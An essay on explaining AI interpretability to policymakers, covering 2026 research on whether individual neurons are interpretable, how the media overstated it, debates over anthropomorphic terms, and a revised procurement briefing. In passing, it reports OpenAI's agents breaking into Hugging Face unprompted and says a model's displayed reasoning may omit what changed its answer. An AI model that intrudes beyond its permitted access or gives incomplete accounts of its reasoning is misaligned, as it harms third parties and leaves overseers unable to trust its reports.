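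*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example of how much a description of a model component can miss. One component of Llama 3.1 8B makes the model more likely to output "John" in two unrelated cases, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when that component activates doesn't mention John. Researchers can report which texts activate a component and how the output changed when they switched it off, but neither result shows that the component does nothing else, or that the model represents the concept nowhere else.

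Explaining an answer by a single cause has the same problem. An adviser who says Claude answered "Austin" because it had activated "Texas" leaves out a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, which the researchers who traced that answer also found. Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons mostly represent related concepts. The adviser can safely say that replacing Texas with California changed the answer to "Sacramento", because that describes an experiment and leaves room for other causes.

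### "Nobody knows how it works"

Anthropic's information sheet also contains the sentence "nobody understands how large language models work". This is too sweeping as a complete account, even though it sounds modest. *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* (Anthropic, 2023) puts it better, saying that researchers know the arithmetic exactly but don't know why it produces the behaviour they see.

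In November 2026 the physicist Barak Shoshany asked a university audience which group of people fully understands how models like GPT or Claude work. The answer on the slide was that no one does and that AIs are black boxes. Henry (2026), in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, objects that this conflates two claims, that nobody can look inside and that nobody fully understands what is there. A customer who rents a model sees only its input and output text, but anyone with the weights can inspect every activation. Henry compares this to a worm with 302 neurons. Biologists have had its complete wiring diagram since the 1980s but still argue about what the wiring does.

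kripken (2026) discusses a preprint by Olivia Guest and two colleagues whose title uses "mysticism" to describe making a mystery of a known mechanism. They have a point about the arithmetic, which is known. But researchers still had to run experiments to find out that Gemma-3-27B uses a rhyme stored at the line break, while a smaller model in the same family goes back to the rhyming word.

Claims about how little is known can also be falsely precise. Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) relays a statement by Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside leading models. The figure is probably fair as a way of saying "very little", but it has no clear meaning as a measurement because there is no agreed definition of 100% understanding.

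A regulator who hears only that nobody knows how a model works may not think to ask the company for anything. Yet the company can report what it rewarded in training, which tests it ran and what the product can access without explaining any of the model's neurons. A briefing could say, "Engineers can reproduce every calculation the model makes, but they can explain only some of its answers, and only partly."

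### What neurons do: a view that changed in 2026

In a transformer, a neuron is one number in the middle of a layer's feed-forward network. Whenever that number isn't zero, the neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by the number, to the running vector. A model would be much easier to understand if each neuron had one job.

For years, most interpretability researchers thought that individual neurons didn't each represent a single concept. The best-known example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same neuron for unrelated concepts. Several labs therefore trained substitutes for the neurons to separate these concepts, including the one used to make the map of the carrot couplet.

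Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire helped establish the old view, but in October 2026 he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and other researchers had misread the evidence. The cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape. A fox's pointed face and a jet of flame also activate it, and round objects reduce its activation. When Cammarata gave InceptionV1 newer design features without changing its size or training data, the share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer rose from almost none to 99–100%, so size alone can't have made that layer unreadable.

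The essay's main figure for language models comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. A neuron's value can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts these two "poles" separately. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

Other teams had been moving in this direction. In January 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) reported that a model's own neurons gave as compact a description of its computation as the trained substitutes did. In November, Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues,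 2026), found that most neurons in another Qwen model have a single role or one that far outweighs the rest, though some have mixed roles.

Set beside older figures, these results look like a revolution:

| Work | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, ordinary design | Neurons for which a person quickly found a clear reading | 35% |
| Same work, modified design | The same | 60% |
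| OpenAI, 2023, as recalled by Cammarata | Neurons that software could explain, on the most generous measure | 1.7% |
| Cammarata | Neuron poles with one main job | About 90% |
| Tigges and colleagues | Correct predictions, from a written description, of whether a neuron would fire, compared with random text | 95% |
| Shone and Dunlap | Cases in which a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once | About 1% or fewer |

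Hardly any two rows measure the same thing, and the models and tools also differ, so the difference between 1.7 and 90 can't be read as progress. Cammarata warns that his figure depends on the threshold for counting weak activations and on what counts as "one thing". He calls the essay a working hypothesis and the number a rough indication, which he kept because early reviewers felt "unanchored" without one.

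Headlines and summaries soon dropped the caveats in Cammarata's essay. In China, *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026) claims in its headline that 99% of neurons are clearly visible, but its text ties that figure to the last layer of modern image models. *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* (Landymore, 2026) says in its summary line that the essay argues people can "precisely map" how models think, but its text says only that there may be a way to see it. Cammarata has acknowledged that some people took his claims too far.

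Experts disagree about what the work is worth. According to Newsroom America, Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but no big change to the overall picture. The companion paper has since added measurements, and outsiders have begun to check them. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neurons they counted at each token, and the model's average penalty rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026) points out in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that this count left out a block of neurons that is always on. With that block included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%.

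The same post applies the 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons needed rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. I think the number matters more than the share for anyone hoping for explanations. Even if each of 286,000 neurons had a clear one-line description, nobody could give an applicant the list as the reason for a decision. A test of the 90% claim itself is still to come.

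The dispute does not invalidate the rhyme experiments. Their mapping method was developed from the old view, but their main findings are based on changes to the real model.

### Briefing an official on a finding that may not last

The observation about InceptionV1 also survived. Cats' faces and car fronts still activate that neuron, and only the explanation changed. A briefing ages better if it keeps what researchers saw apart from how they interpret it, and if it tells the official which decisions depend on the interpretation. For the neuron work, that might look like this:

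> Until recently, most researchers thought that individual neurons in language models mixed unrelated concepts. Studies of open models in October and November 2026 suggest that most neurons have one main function. Other researchers doubt that this makes whole models much easier to explain, and outsiders can't tell whether it holds for closed models. The bill's testing rules don't depend on this finding, but a rule requiring companies to inspect neurons would, so it would be worth checking for new results before drafting one.

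The note leaves out the 90% figure because an official would remember it but couldn't use it. testingthewaters (2026) raises the doubt about closed models in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, but otherwise expects at least some of the work to carry over.

We can tell the official what neurons are good for today without settling the dispute. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that selected neurons generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than software trained on labelled examples. An inspector choosing a filter this year should probably still choose the trained software.

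The *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment for governments chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, handles changing evidence in a similar way. Its January 2025 edition explains models mainly through the stages of their development instead of through analogies, and separates the model from the system built around it. It says developers understand little about how their models operate because training produces the behaviour and nobody programs it line by line. It also points out gaps in the evidence. "Understand little" still doesn't separate the known arithmetic from the unexplained behaviour, but the report is dated and has later editions, so readers can see which claims to check again.

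### What research on explanation suggests

Most research on how to explain complicated things is older than chatbots, and its subjects were mostly students and members of the public.

Spiro and colleagues, who studied how medical students learn, warned in *Multiple Analogies for Complex Concepts* (1989) that a good first analogy can hinder later learning, because students keep applying it where it fails. They recommended adding further analogies, each chosen to correct a particular error. For example, a muscle fibre works somewhat like a rowing crew, with many small arms pulling the same load. But rowers pull in time and the arms in a muscle don't, so the teacher needs a second analogy to show how the arms move.

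An adviser could explain a language model with one metaphor, then correct it with another. Comparing the model to a blurry JPEG explains why a chatbot gets facts wrong, but not how it can recite a novel. Comparing it to a person who half remembers most songs and knows a few by heart explains both. This comparison also misleads, because people keep learning songs, while the model's weights stay fixed while people use it. Each correction takes time, and an official with ten minutes may remember only the first metaphor.

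People also overrate how much they have understood. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, had students rate their understanding of devices such as zips, flush toilets and helicopters. After writing out step by step how some of these work, the students rated themselves lower. Their ratings fell much less for facts such as capital cities. A committee that accepts "it predicts the next word" may likewise overrate its understanding. An adviser can find out by asking a member to describe, step by step, what happens after someone asks for their data to be deleted from a model.

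Cases may teach more than definitions do. Been Kim of Google DeepMind had chess grandmasters learn ideas from the chess program AlphaZero by solving board positions, without a verbal explanation. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), the grandmasters got better at solving the positions, and their comments suggested that they grasped some of the ideas, though it was hard to tell how completely. Grandmasters start with far more knowledge of chess than most legislators have of software, so the result may not carry over. Still, it is easy to give an official two deletion requests and ask which one a filter would satisfy.

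Advisers sometimes leave out uncertainty because they fear losing trust. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested this in five experiments (one on the BBC News website) with 5,780 people, using topics such as immigration and global warming. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words instead of as a numerical range. Gustafson and Rice (2020) reviewed the research and found more harm from reports that scientists disagree with one another.

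The main doubt about the neuron findings is that experts disagree about definitions. An adviser might keep more trust by writing "85–95%" than by describing that disagreement, but nobody has calculated such a range, so it would be false precision. It is better to say what the researchers disagree about and accept a small loss of trust.

### Replace the human words, or keep them with limits

*How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (Bender and Inie, 2026) recommends that writers describe what software does and attribute thinking only to people. Some of the suggested replacements have no drawbacks. "The students used ChatGPT" is as short as "ChatGPT assisted students" and makes it clearer who acted. "Image labelling" describes the task at least as well as "image recognition".

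Some of the replacement terms that Bender and Inie suggest lose information. They suggest "undesirable output" for "hallucination", but a rude answer is also undesirable, and a buyer needs to know that the chatbot made something up. For "goal" they suggest "success condition", which works when a developer has written one down. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face although nobody had made that a condition of success, and an official needs a word for the result they kept working towards. "AI agent" becomes "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator", which they chose partly for its unappealing acronym. This term does convey that the system can operate other software. Bender and Inie admit that some of the new phrases are longer and clunky, but think it may do people good to slow down.

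Other researchers keep mental words but define them. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) borrow the idea of conscious access from research on the mind. They use it for information that a model can report, control and reason with flexibly, and take no position on whether the model experiences anything. The definition gives other researchers something to test, which "undesirable output" does not. But the same introduction also contains the phrase "a window into a model's thought processes", and a legislator who hears only that phrase won't know about the definition.

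Neither school can point to large effects on public opinion. In the experiment by Hou and colleagues, human-like wording made little or no measurable difference to most of the views they asked about. So it makes sense to decide word by word, using the functional term when it is as short and informative as the mental one. Otherwise, a writer can keep the mental word and state its limit in the same sentence, as in "The agent kept trying, meaning that it ran another command whenever one failed."

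The FrameWorks Institute, which studies how Americans think about public issues, mostly agrees with Bender and Inie. In *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI*, its chief executive, Kendall-Taylor (2026), advises advocates to explain that people make AI products, that the makers and their data have biases, and that policymakers can hold them in check. Kendall-Taylor also warns against making AI sound unstoppable, as Senator Chris Van Hollen did by comparing the Senate to a glacier and the risks of AI to a rushing stream.

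Kendall-Taylor argues that talk of agents with motives leads people to propose keeping the agents out or punishing them, when they should be examining the companies. The article gives no figures for this, and the insider comparison is a counterexample, since it treats a model somewhat like an employee and still holds the organisation responsible. The advice is also explicitly intended to increase demand for regulation. A civil servant who briefs both opponents and supporters of regulation can't adopt all of it, but can use its factual point that companies choose the data, the rewards and the release date.

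### A briefing, before and after

Suppose a city's housing office is about to buy a chatbot, and an adviser sends the managers these 100 words:

> The chatbot runs on a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, so it is among the most capable available. It reads a question, focuses on the important words and predicts the answer one word at a time, which means it cannot plan. It has compressed its training texts into general patterns and keeps no copies. Nobody knows how it works inside, although scientists showed that 90% of its neurons are understandable. When it invents a fact, the cause is a gap in its training data. It keeps learning from its users, and its displayed reasoning shows how it reached each answer.

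Nearly every sentence resembles something an expert has said. A revised version could read:

> The model computes a probability for every chunk of text that could come next, software picks one, and the model runs again. Users' corrections don't change the model, but the supplier can replace it or change the product around it. Tests on the office's own cases are the best guide to the model's ability. The model is like a blurry copy of its training texts, so staff must check facts against the source. The comparison fails for texts that were common in training, which a model may repeat word for word. As of December 2026, how the model reaches its answers is unsettled, though researchers can partly explain some answers. Some models choose a word several words before writing it, and the supplier hasn't shown whether this one does. The reasoning it displays may omit something that changed the answer.

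| First version | What changed | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 trillion parameters, so among the most capable | Tests on the office's own cases replace the number | Size doesn't measure ability |
| Reads a question and focuses on the important words | Deleted | A heavy attention weight doesn't show that a word mattered, and the purchase doesn't depend on it |
| One word at a time, so it cannot plan | Describes the output, and leaves planning open for this model | Some models compute a coming word in advance |
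| General patterns and no copies | A blurry copy, with the exception stated | Some models can reproduce whole books |
| Nobody knows how it works | Split between "known" and "unsettled" | The procedure is known; the reasons for most answers are not |
| 90% of its neurons are understandable | Deleted | The estimate is for a different model, and no decision here depends on it |
| Invented facts come from a gap in the data | An instruction to check facts | A strong but misleading association can also cause a false answer |
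| Keeps learning from its users | Corrections don't change the model, but the supplier can | The weights stay fixed in use, and the product may not |
| The reasoning shows how it reached each answer | It may omit something | Models often leave out a hint that changed their answer |

The revision is 28 words longer, and the managers who read it will probably forget some of the limits. It gives the two points they most need, checking facts and testing on real cases, as instructions, so they can remember those even if they forget the explanations. A lawyer deciding whether the office needs a copyright licence would need a different briefing that says which texts this model can reproduce and from what prompts.
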